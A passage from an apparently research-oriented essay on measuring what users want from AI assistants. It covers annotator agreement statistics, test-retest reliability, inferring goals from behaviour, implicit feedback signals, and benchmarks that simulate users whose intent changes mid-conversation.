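Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If the annotators had agreed on 35 decided and 35 undecided users, with the same 15 disagreements each way, the observed agreement would still be 0.70 but kappa would be 0.40. Evaluators should therefore publish the whole table. In the original table, the second annotator agreed on only 10 of the 25 users the first called undecided.

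Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. Fleiss' kappa works for any fixed number of annotators per session. Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can count a 3 versus a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 versus a 4.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected from random labelling, but not for agreement that arises because labellers make the same guess, for example that anyone who types a long request has made up their mind.

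The 70% agreement in the example puts only loose limits on accuracy. If every user really was either decided or undecided, exactly one annotator is right in each of the 30 disputed sessions. Their average accuracy could then be anywhere from 15%, if both are wrong in all the other 70, to 85%, if both are right in all of them. Higher agreement widens this range, and with perfect agreement accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

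The worst case is rarely plausible, but labellers can plausibly share much smaller errors. Chu and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.96 by discussing their ratings, but this brought the ratings hardly any closer to the users' own.

### Three reasons to disagree

Low agreement shows that something is wrong, and how to fix it depends on the cause. Two annotators who give different answers can't both have the one correct label.

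Careless annotators tend to contradict themselves when the evaluator gives them the same session again without telling them. The evaluator can replace them or average over more people.

Labellers sometimes disagree because the guideline is unclear. Two careful labellers might understand a session the same way, but one counts a user who asks for two versions as undecided, while the other uses that label only if the user expresses doubt. In that case, the evaluator should rewrite the guideline and have them label the sessions again.

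Finally, annotators may disagree because the question has no settled answer. One annotator might say the essay writer wanted a "formal" tone at the first turn, and another might say "wry". More careful annotators and clearer definitions won't help, because the writer had no particular tone in mind. Averaging the votes would be misleading, since seven out of ten for "formal" would look like a good label. The evaluator should instead allow "not settled yet" as an answer, or keep the disagreement in the label.

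Kappa is low in all three cases. An evaluator can check for carelessness by giving annotators some sessions twice, then revise the guideline and see whether agreement rises. If careful annotators still disagree, the user may not have decided, or may have known the answer and never mentioned it, as with the unpaid loan. The evaluator can find out which only by asking the user.

Inconsistent judgments by one labeller may not indicate carelessness. In *Relatively Relevant*, Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin (2010) looked at pairs of nearly identical documents that the same assessor had judged for relevance to the same search query. In one collection of web pages, the documents in inconsistently judged pairs were on average 248 places apart in the judging order, compared with 165 for consistently judged pairs. In another, the averages were 455 and 207. Random slips should not become more common as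 documents are judged further apart, so these differences suggest that some of the inconsistency had another cause.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that assessors' idea of relevance shifts as they work. They suspect that assessors without a detailed description of the information need compare each document with earlier ones, and gradually forget the earliest. In the second collection, the gap almost disappeared for pairs where the assessor called one document highly relevant and its near-duplicate irrelevant (221 places against 207), so those inconsistencies may be mostly slips. Likewise, an annotator's idea of "undecided" could shift as they label 100 essay sessions.

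### The airport query

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) reports several kinds of disagreement in one set of labels. A test collection is a fixed set of documents and queries, with judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. The one studied came from the 2019 round of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. It had 43 queries from the Bing search engine's logs, with no description of what each searcher wanted. An assessor had graded short passages for each query as perfectly relevant, highly relevant, related or non-relevant.

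Eight retrieval researchers regraded many of these passages, with two researchers assigned to each query, and wrote down what they thought each searcher needed. Fleiss' kappa among the original assessor and the two new annotators ranged from 0.17 to 0.28 across four groups of queries. When Parry and colleagues merged the four grades into two, relevant and not relevant, kappa ranged from 0.31 to 0.44.

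One of the hardest queries, "is cdg airport in main paris", about Charles de Gaulle airport, had a kappa of 0.08. The two new annotators interpreted the need in nearly the same way. Both thought the searcher wanted the exact distance to Paris and reserved the top grade for passages that gave the distance or travel time succinctly. They disagreed mainly about the lower grades. One rejected most passages for lacking travel details, while the other accepted them as related because they mentioned that the airport was near Paris.

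A clearer definition of "related" might have fixed much of this, but it would not have tested the idea the annotators shared. The searcher typed a yes-or-no question and may have been content to learn that the airport is outside the city.

The annotators disagreed more deeply about the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), where kappa was 0.06. One imagined the sibling of someone with cerebral palsy, who wanted to know what to expect. The other rejected almost every passage, having imagined a reader with medical knowledge who already knew the definitions and needed only the connection between the two conditions. The real searcher may have been either of these people, or someone who had just come across the word and hadn't decided how much they wanted to know.

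In a follow-up with three queries, Parry and colleagues gave half the annotators one written description of the need and half another. Agreement was still lower on the hardest query than on one of medium difficulty. They conclude that the wording of the query causes most of the disagreement, whatever description annotators have. That conclusion is tentative because their figures compare different queries, not the same query with and without a description.

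The new annotators also agreed more with each other than with the original assessor. On binary relevance, Cohen's kappa between the two new annotators was 0.34 to 0.47, depending on the group, but averaged only 0.28 to 0.31 when the comparison included the original assessor. The new annotators shared a profession and a set of instructions, which would help them agree whether or not their judgements were closer to what the searchers wanted.

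### Rankings that survive disagreement

People who evaluate search engines tolerate such disagreement because they mostly want to know which system is better. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether judgments from different assessors would give the same answer to that question. NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, had 14 assessors produce three independent sets of judgments for 48 queries. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the overlap between assessors was only 0.42 to 0.49, where 1 would mean that they picked the same relevant documents.

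Voorhees then ranked the search systems using different combinations of the judgments. She compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. NIST reports an average tau of 0.938, so only about 3 in every 100 pairs of systems swapped order. It also reports similar results with other queries, measures and groups of assessors.

Parry and colleagues largely confirmed this on the newer collection, with an average tau of 0.88 to 0.90, so 5 or 6 in every 100 pairs of systems changed places. However, systems based on large language models, or trained to imitate them, moved more than most. GPT-4o dropped significantly when it re-ordered the results of a simple keyword search, while a smaller model called RankZephyr often rose. Scores also generally fell under the new judgments, even though the ranking stayed largely stable.

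When passages were ranked by the new annotators' combined grades, as if by a search system, the ranking scored about 0.81 out of 1 against the original judgments, on a measure that rewards putting the best passages near the top. The best search systems already score 0.78 to 0.80. Parry and colleagues suggest that a system scoring above 0.81 may have learned the original assessor's interpretation of the queries rather than become better at search.

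The ranking of systems can stay the same even when annotators disagree, provided their disagreements average out over many queries and don't consistently favour one system. When users' intent is still forming, disagreements could easily favour one system. Suppose one assistant writes a confident first draft and another offers three short openings to choose from. An annotator who assumes most users are decided will consistently prefer the first assistant, and one who assumes they are undecided will prefer the second. Replacing one annotator with the other would reverse the ranking, however many sessions they judged. If all the annotators assumed users were decided, the ranking would be stable but might still be wrong.

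### Model judges that agree with people

Evaluators increasingly use language models as annotators, and often justify this by showing that a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, the models agreed with the human annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. When choosing which of two dialogues would satisfy the user more, the two human annotators had a kappa of 0.189 with each other. Two models, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, had an average kappa of 0.337 with the humans.

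We would expect the models to agree with people more often than people agree with each other if people's choices are noisier than the models'. Suppose that one dialogue in each pair is the more popular choice, and that each person independently picks it with probability p. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and a judge that always picks the popular choice agrees with a person with probability p. When nobody called a tie, the humans agreed with each other 65.1% of the time, which gives p ≈ 0.775. Such a judge should therefore agree with them about 77.5% of the time, which is close to the models' average of 76.3%.

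This calculation is rough, since some pairs are surely easier than others, but it suggests that the models predicted what people tend to choose about as well as any judge could. An evaluator who wants to know what outside readers would say about these dialogues can reasonably use the models, perhaps instead of paying a third annotator.

The agreement figures don't show that outside readers are right about the user, because the models and the humans read the same dialogues, used the same criteria and lacked the same information. A language model played the user, so there was no real user's opinion to check the labels against, and the study accordingly calls its measure "presumed satisfaction".

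The models also called ties less often than the human annotators, who answered "about the same" in 22% of their ratings. Gemma 4 called a tie in only 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini in 7.4%. A tie between two dialogues isn't the same as an undecided user. But a judge that almost always picks a winner is still a poor choice for labelling intents that may be unsettled, unless the evaluator first checks that it will mark unsettled intents as unsettled.

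As with search engines, the models agreed better on comparisons than on scores. Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini separately rated how well the assistant had adapted to the simulated user's personality, and their ratings for individual groups of dialogues correlated at only 0.15. Gemma 4 gave the lowest score unless the adaptation was explicit, while GPT-5-mini gave the assistant credit for being calm and organized. Yet they agreed closely (0.92) on which personality traits made the most difference when the assistant was told about them.

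### When the same user answers twice

An evaluator can compare a user's answers at different times instead of comparing two annotators. Suppose 200 essay writers rate how restrained they want their essay to be, from 1 to 7, before the first draft, halfway through and when they accept the result. Researchers often treat the correlation between two rounds of answers, called the test-retest correlation, as a measure of reliability. But someone who answered 3 and then 6 may have misread the scale or changed their mind, and the correlation falls either way. Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments on the 1972, 1973, 1974, and 1978 General Social Surveys*, call this the fundamental problem with the design.

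They also describe how people without a definite answer produce one. Someone evenly divided about a statement may "flip a mental coin" and agree with it, even though the correct answer is "I'm undecided". Interviewers can cause this too. Someone whose true answer for the ideal number of children is "five or six" may say five if the interviewer insists on one number.

The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 that a third round of answers can separate error from change. Long (2025), in *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use*, sets out the method. Random error weakens every correlation by the same factor, however far apart the rounds are, whereas real change builds up over time. Let R be the reliability, which here means the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them. Let s12 be the stability from the first round to the second, meaning the correlation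 between what people really wanted at those times, and let s23 be the same for the second and third. The correlations between their answers are then:

- r12 = R × s12
- r23 = R × s23
- r13 = R × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves R. Dividing r13 by R then gives the stability from first to third:

- reliability = r12 × r23 / r13
- stability from first to third = r13² / (r12 × r23)

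Suppose r12 = 0.6, r23 = 0.7 and r13 = 0.5. The reliability is 0.42 / 0.5 = 0.84 and the stability is 0.25 / 0.42 ≈ 0.60. An evaluator who took the correlation of 0.5 as the reliability would think half the variance in the ratings was noise. On Heise's account, the ratings are fairly reliable and the writers' wishes changed.

Stability here means only that the writers stay in the same order. Long compares it to age, since everyone gets older but the order from youngest to oldest stays the same. If the assistant's drafts moved every writer two points towards restraint, the method would still show perfect stability, so an evaluator should also check the averages.

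### What repeated questions may break

Heise's method needs several assumptions:

- The answers are equally reliable in every round.
- Errors in one round are unrelated to errors in other rounds and to what people really want.
- What people want in the third round depends on what they wanted in the first only through the second.
- Whatever else changes their wishes between rounds is unrelated to what they wanted before.

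The table shows how the estimates respond when some of these fail. The numbers are invented, and start from the example above.

| Case | r12 | r23 | r13 | Estimated reliability | Estimated stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Writers remember and repeat their previous answer | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Some writers return to their first idea | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
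| Half the writers answer at random | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

When the rounds are ten minutes apart, a writer who remembers choosing 5 may choose it again to be consistent, which carries any error over to the next round. Cernat, Lugtig and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing and relaxing assumptions in quasi-simplex models*, found that memory can make answers look more reliable, and opinions less stable, than they are. (The quasi-simplex model is the statistical name for this kind of method.) If the memory effect were slightly stronger than the one in the table, the estimated reliability would be above 1, which is not a possible value.

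A writer might also try an emotional essay and then return to the restraint they first wanted. Their first wish then directly affects the third round, and the method counts part of the temporary change as error. Long suspects that something similar has inflated estimates of how stable people's media habits are. The corrected estimates are about 0.9, yet studies that follow individuals find that changes in those habits go along with changes in political views.

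The last row of the table matters most for still-forming intent. If half the writers have no preference and pick a number at random each time, with the same average and spread as everyone else, all three correlations fall by half. The estimated reliability also falls, but the estimated stability doesn't change. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that the questionnaire is bad and the writers' preferences are fairly stable, when half the writers had no preference to measure.

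Political scientists have had this argument about voters. Long recounts that Philip Converse took people's inconsistent survey answers as a sign that many had no real political attitudes, while Christopher Achen and others argued that the questions were unreliable and the underlying attitudes were quite stable. Heise's method can't settle this dispute because it counts random answers as error whatever their cause.

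Equal reliability is also doubtful for an intent that forms during the work. Cernat and colleagues give the example of students whose attitudes to studying crystallize at university, so their later answers contain less error. If reliability varies, the first formula gives only the reliability of the middle round, and the estimate of stability can be wrong. For example, if reliability rises from 0.4 to 0.8 to 0.9, a true stability of 0.80 is estimated as 0.60.

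Reactivity is also a problem, because the first question may make writers think about restraint and so change what they want. The method would correctly count that as change, but writers who weren't asked may have changed less.

In data from the British Household Panel Survey, Cernat and colleagues found that such violations altered the results in 4 of the 22 cases they examined. That is reassuring for annual surveys, but less so for one that questions the same people three times in half an hour.

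With only three rounds, the equations fit almost any set of correlations, so the evaluator can't detect most failed assumptions from the data. The estimates are also imprecise when stability is low, and small departures from the assumed pattern of change can bias them badly, as *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* reports. A fourth round would let the evaluator test some of the assumptions, but it would also prompt the writers once more to make up their minds.

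## Can intent be read from what users do?

An evaluator who can't question the essay writer can still see from the logs that the writer asked for several changes, copied one draft and left. Logging doesn't interrupt the writer or rely on their memory or their ability to describe what they want. But someone has to interpret each action, and most have more than one plausible meaning.

| What the user does | Usual reading | Another possible reading |
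|---|---|---|
| Clicks on a result | It looked relevant | It was at the top of the page |
| Spends a long time on something | It was valuable | It was confusing, or hard to stop |
| Accepts or copies a draft | It met their conditions | They ran out of time |
| Edits a draft | The parts they changed broke a condition | They thought of the condition while editing |
| Rephrases a request | The reply missed what they meant | They now want something else |
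| Asks for a correction or addition | The reply was wrong or incomplete | The reply gave them a new idea |
| Leaves | They had what they needed | They gave up |

### Follow-up messages

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message after the first in just over 100 conversations. It used one category for praise and four for dissatisfaction: rephrasing the request, saying the reply was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for missing information. Two annotators agreed fairly well on whether a message was praise, dissatisfaction or neither (kappa 0.74). In 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, they counted 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onwards as feedback.

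If the scheme counts nearly every late message as feedback, it hardly allows for users who are still working out what they want. One of the paper's examples of implied dissatisfaction is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" As with the request for Christopher Nolan's films, the user may have wanted labels all along or thought of them only after seeing the plot. Praise can also mislead, since some users praised a model for going along with harmful requests, apparently to encourage it.

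Follow-up messages contain information that the original request lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models improve 1,000 replies from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. A larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. For a smaller model, the rates were 53% and 26%. These figures are approximate because they rely on a model's ratings of whether each problem was fixed, and those ratings agreed only weakly with a human check on real conversations (kappa 0.24).

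In some cases, only the reply written with the complaint fixed the problem. A judge model that saw the request but not the complaint preferred that reply in 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

Before the experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to remove complaints that applied only to one user, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The filter kept 47.9% of the complaints. This filtering makes sense for improving a model for everybody, but an evaluator studying individual intent would want the complaints it removed.

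### From an action to a goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe a general way to infer what someone wants from what they do. The observer predicts how a person would act if they had each possible goal, then works backwards using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the goal seemed before the person did anything. For the middle term, researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they tend to choose better options but sometimes don't. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, choices are completely random when β is zero and approach optimal as β goes to infinity.

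*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies this formula to many kinds of behaviour by treating each as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. Accepting a draft, for instance, is a choice not to ask for another.

Suppose the assistant has written a wry draft, and the evaluator thinks the writer is equally likely to want a wry essay or a restrained one. The right tone is worth 3 points more to the writer than the wrong one. Asking again would get the right tone but take time and effort worth c points. Accepting the draft is therefore worth c points more than asking again if the writer wants a wry essay, and c − 3 points more if they want a restrained one. With β = 1, the writer accepts with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−c)) in the first case and 1 / (1 + e^(3 − c)) in the second.

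| Cost of asking again (c) | Chance of accepting if they want wry | Chance of accepting if they want restrained | Probability that they want wry, given that they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 12% | 86% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% | 53% |

In the middle row, for example, the answer is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) = 0.66. The same acceptance is good evidence of a taste for wry writing if asking again is easy, but almost no evidence if it is a nuisance. The log doesn't record how much trouble asking again is, which depends on the writer's patience, their deadline, and whether they expect the next draft to be any better.

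More data can increase the error caused by a wrong assumption. If the writer accepts wry drafts in three separate sessions, an evaluator who assumes a cost of 1 will be 99.6% sure that the writer likes wry essays. If the cost is actually 5, the evaluator should be only 59% sure.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) warns that if noisy rationality can't explain people's behaviour when their goal is known, it can't recover the right goal from behaviour either. An evaluator could therefore tell some people exactly what essay to get, then check whether noisy rationality predicts which drafts they accept.

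The example also leaves out a writer who hasn't settled on a tone. The evaluator could add "undecided" as a third possibility, but would then have to guess how undecided people behave. Some will accept the wry draft because nothing better comes to mind, and others will ask for more drafts to see other options.

### The same behaviour, several goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a person's actions alone can't show what they want. It describes a person using a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward function could have produced them when paired with some planner. Collecting more logs doesn't help, because this is true even if the observer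 knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. But here some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Suppose the essay writer turned down eight drafts and accepted the ninth. All four of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | What the writer wants | How they pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | A restrained but revealing essay | Asks for changes until they get it, with some mistakes |
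| Indifferent | Nothing | Would do the same whatever they wanted |
| Greedy | To do exactly what they did at each step | Always does what they want most at that moment |
| Contrary | To avoid exactly what they did at each step | Always does what they want least at that moment |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The three absurd explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so they are about as short as any explanation can be, at least in a reasonable programming language. The sensible one also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes it longer. They do show that reversing both the goal and the planner gives an explanation of about the same length, so simplicity can't even be used to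 tell whether a user wants a restrained essay or wants to avoid one.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. Observation alone can't supply these. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, and the effort of asking again is another. People routinely make similar assumptions about each other and often agree, although Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person.

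Knowing how someone reached a decision can also help reveal their intent. In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and bets against Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want to win his money and expect to succeed because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his manner that he has the better hand. The bet is consistent with both explanations, but her reasoning would show which is right, if we could interpret it correctly. The thoughts users voice while working might likewise help an evaluator infer their intent.

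Evaluators can easily dismiss absurd explanations, but it is harder to tell whether a writer accepted the ninth draft because they loved it or because they were tired. An evaluator could make asking again easier for a random half of users, perhaps with a single button, and see whether fewer of them accept than in the other half. If so, some acceptances were due to the effort of asking again, assuming the button doesn't change what people want.

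### When the goal changes midway

Baker and colleagues begin with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may have been moving erratically towards one destination, changed her mind, or finished an errand and set off for somewhere else. A method that assumes one fixed goal has to treat some of her steps as noise, so Baker and colleagues also built models in which goals can change or contain smaller goals along the way.

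Suppose the essay writer asks for more emotion five times, then for restraint twice, and that a writer is four times as likely to make a request that matches their goal as one that opposes it. If both goals start out equally likely, a method that assumes the goal never changes gives odds of 4⁵ / 4² = 64 to 1 that the writer wants an emotional essay, a probability of 98%. A method that allows a 10% chance of the goal switching before each new request puts that probability at 27%.

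The 10% is another assumption the evaluator has to make. If it is too high, the method will treat every careless message as a change of mind, and in the extreme only the latest request will count. Both methods also assume that the writer wanted one of the two tones at every moment.

People may also behave inconsistently because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case mathematically. Its example is someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. The observer sees which films the person picks, but not how much they enjoy them.

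How much the observer can learn depends on how the person learns. The weaker of the paper's two assumptions is that the person has "no regret", meaning that the average gap between what they got and what they would have got by always choosing the single best option shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then find the person's best option by predicting that they will repeat their last choice. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much the person values each option. Someone who has settled on thrillers will keep picking them whether they find comedies nearly as good or unbearable.

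The stronger assumption is that people's estimates of each option's value become accurate, but their choices stay noisily rational. Because they still sometimes choose options other than the one they value most, an observer can recover how much they value each option from how often they choose it.

For the essay, the weaker result means that an evaluator might learn from behaviour which draft the writer settled on, but not whether another draft would have been almost as good, which they need to know to score a different assistant's draft. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that a person's true values are fixed from the start, as in the discovery account of preferences. If the writer instead constructs their taste while reading, there is no fixed set of values to recover.

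### Choosing an answer

*IPQA* (Kim, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark whose ground truth comes partly from a user's choice. It uses 7,730 questions from online communities where people post a question, explain the background and later accept one of the answers. GPT-5-mini read each question's background and listed the asker's possible intents. A model then split the accepted answer into pieces of information and matched each piece to the intents it addressed. Any intent with at least one match was labeled a "core intent", meaning one the asker prioritized.

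This relies on satisficing, the idea that people with limited time choose something good enough instead of searching for the best. Kim and colleagues reason that if an answer was good enough, the intents it addressed were the ones that mattered. But that doesn't follow, because a user can accept an answer without needing every part of it. An intent that the answer ignored may also have mattered a great deal, if none of the other answers addressed it either.

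In the paper's example, someone travelling to Lviv asks which dishes are typical of western Ukraine. The listed intents are to taste authentic food, identify unique dishes and get practical recommendations. The asker picks an answer that describes the dishes, and the first two intents become the core ones. But the answer also recommends three restaurants, so it isn't obvious why getting practical recommendations isn't a core intent too.

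Choosing an answer may also help form the intent it supposedly reveals. Kim and colleagues partly guard against this by drawing the list of intents only from what the asker wrote beforehand, so an intent that first arose while reading an answer can't be listed. But the answers can still change which of the listed intents matter most. The traveller may have cared equally about all three until a good description of the local pork made the dishes seem more important. The benchmark also can't record new wishes, such as if the traveller now most wants to try Lviv's old tradition of coffee and pastries, which the chosen answer mentions. The labels therefore fit what the asker wanted when accepting an answer better than what they wanted when asking, although the benchmark has models predict them from the question and the asker's earlier posts.

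Two graduate students checked whether the intents and pieces of information for 400 of the questions matched the texts, and they gave identical scores about 90% of the time. They did not check whether the askers would have agreed. Among six fairly small models, the highest average F1 score was 0.51 out of 1. F1 combines the share of predicted intents that were right with the share of core intents found. Models did best when they saw the intents behind the asker's earlier questions. However, another model had derived those intents by nearly the same method used to make the answer key, so some of the improvement may come from learning how the labels were made.

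Kim and colleagues concede that people may accept an answer because it is well written, arrived at the right time, had many votes, or came from someone who seemed authoritative. They suggest asking users to state their priorities as a further check.

### Leaving without a complaint

Users who leave without complaining give an evaluator even less evidence. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 English WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. They call a failure invisible if something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign. Using Claude Opus 4.6 to detect failures, they found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, 12% were visible and 9% were a mixture.

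The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the user stops before the problem is solved. Another common type was the "silent mismatch", in which the user gets a plausible answer to something other than what they wanted.

The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of conversations, the user sent only one message and so had almost no opportunity to complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. They also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-message requests, and the failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which is almost unavoidable when the user sends only one message.

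It is also uncertain whether the users considered these failures, because models did the annotation and nobody asked the users. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the transcripts directly, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.16 for walkaways and 0.50 for silent mismatches. Potts and Sudhof then had three models tag each conversation for 63 specific signs, such as the user correcting the assistant, and showed the two annotators only a summary of those tags. Kappa rose to 0.81 for walkaways and 0.73 for silent mismatches.

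But two annotators who read the same short summary will agree more easily than two who read the whole conversation, even if the summary is wrong. Agreement was low on some of the tags most relevant to unsettled intent. Kappa was 0.21 for whether the assistant had gone ahead without asking for clarification, and 0.20 for whether it had silently made an assumption.

Silent dissatisfaction is probably common, since ThoughtTrace's users privately reported complaints that they left out of their messages. But we can't tell from silence which users were dissatisfied. If the essay writer reads the formal first draft and leaves, they may have disliked it, found it useful as a starting point, or realized they didn't want to write about the lesson.

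### Using something and endorsing it

Even when people clearly choose to carry on, they may not approve of their choice. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away.

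Drawing on behavioural economics, they model the user of an online platform as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each item has an average value v to the reflective side, and W is what that time would be worth elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q. Whatever the reflective side wants, the item keeps the impulsive side going with probability p. If a visit is worthwhile on average, then:

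- expected session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)
- expected net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The second term in each formula covers the time after the reflective side has had enough. That time makes the session longer but the user worse off. For example, with v = 1.5 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
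| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the session from 10 items to 14, but one makes the user better off and the other makes them much worse off. The platform can't tell the two apart from session length alone. If it keeps raising p to get longer sessions, session length peaks at 15 items, where the net benefit is zero. If it raises p any further, the user stops visiting.

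Kleinberg and colleagues treat only what the user's reflective side wants as the user's real preference. This assumption is reasonable, but it is a normative one of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and no record of behaviour could establish it. Their model is also purely theoretical and concerns feeds of posts and videos, but a similar ambiguity arises when an essay writer asks for a ninth draft. The writer may be learning something from each version, or may just find it hard to resist seeing one more.

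In the model, the user's reflective side decides whether to visit, so a decision to come back is better evidence that the user endorses the service than the length of any one session. But it shows only that the user expects the visit to be worth their time. An evaluator can't tell from it which conditions the essay had to meet.

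## How do current benchmarks set a target for changing intent?

Benchmark builders can avoid having to find out what a user wanted by writing the intent themselves. They give it to a user simulator (a program, usually a language model, that plays the user) and check whether the assistant meets it. But the builder then has to specify what the simulated user wants at every turn, and a user whose intent is still forming has no definite wish at some turns. One 2026 design handles this by having the user announce every change, and another by having the user start with vague wishes that become more specific as drafts arrive.

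### A known task at the end of the conversation

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turn ordinary test questions with checkable answers, such as school mathematics problems, into conversations. They make each question the user's last request, then invent earlier requests that could have led to it.

They write the user's intent at turn t as

I(t) = (f, C, C_rev, y)

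Here f is the task the user wants done, C is the set of details that apply to it, C_rev is the part of C that the user has mentioned so far, and y is the right answer. For someone looking for a vegan restaurant in New York, f is "find a restaurant" and C contains "vegan" and "New York". The intent can change in three ways:

- In a reveal, the user mentions a detail for the first time ("I am vegan"). C_rev grows, but C stays the same.
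- In a revision, the user changes a detail they have already given, such as New York to Brooklyn.
- In a switch, the user moves to a related task, such as booking a table, and some of the details carry over.

GPT 5.1 splits the original question into a task and its details. It then generates wrong values for some details, which the user will give first and correct later, and earlier tasks that share details with the final one. A scheduler spreads these over the conversation so that each wrong value comes before its correction and the user has given every detail by the last turn. In most of the tests, fixed templates then turn each change into a message, with openings like "Wait, I forgot to mention".

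Each message contains only what is new. In one database example, the user writes, "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count." To answer, the assistant has to remember that "them" means female customers born before 1950 in the district of Sokolov.

GPT 5.1 also rejects a conversation if the extracted task has a different answer from the original question, or if a detail invented for an earlier task would change the final answer. The original checker can therefore score the assistant's last reply by comparing a number, running a database query or running a set of software tests, but the earlier replies are not scored.

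### What the lost points measure

Tack and colleagues' main test used two changes of each kind, for a total of seven turns. For four of their nine models, the table shows the percentage of tasks each solved, first when the user gave the whole task in one message and then when the intent changed during the conversation.

| Model | School mathematics | Database queries | Research questions | Software repairs |
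|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

The mathematics scores come from 200 problems, but the software scores come from only 50 tasks. GPT 5.5's fall from 86% to 80% on the software tasks means it solved 40 instead of 43, which could easily be chance.

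GPT 5.1's zero has more to do with a limit on tool calls than with understanding the user. The standard limit on the software tasks was 100 calls per turn, and Tack and colleagues report that several models, including GPT 5.1, used all of them. Nearly all the calls were for searching and reading the code, and fewer than 4 in 100 ran or changed anything. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also scored zero. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 reached the limit so readily that the researchers gave them 200 calls. DeepSeek's unchanged 76% and GPT 5.1's zero were therefore scored under different limits.

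The mathematics results are more informative because Tack and colleagues ran controls. A longer conversation didn't lower scores by itself. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% with one change of each kind over four turns, and 87.5% when the user also repeated three messages. When three further changes replaced the repeats, it scored 82.0%. Switches lowered scores the most. GPT 5.5 scored 96.0% with two reveals alone, 97.0% with two revisions and 87.5% with two switches.

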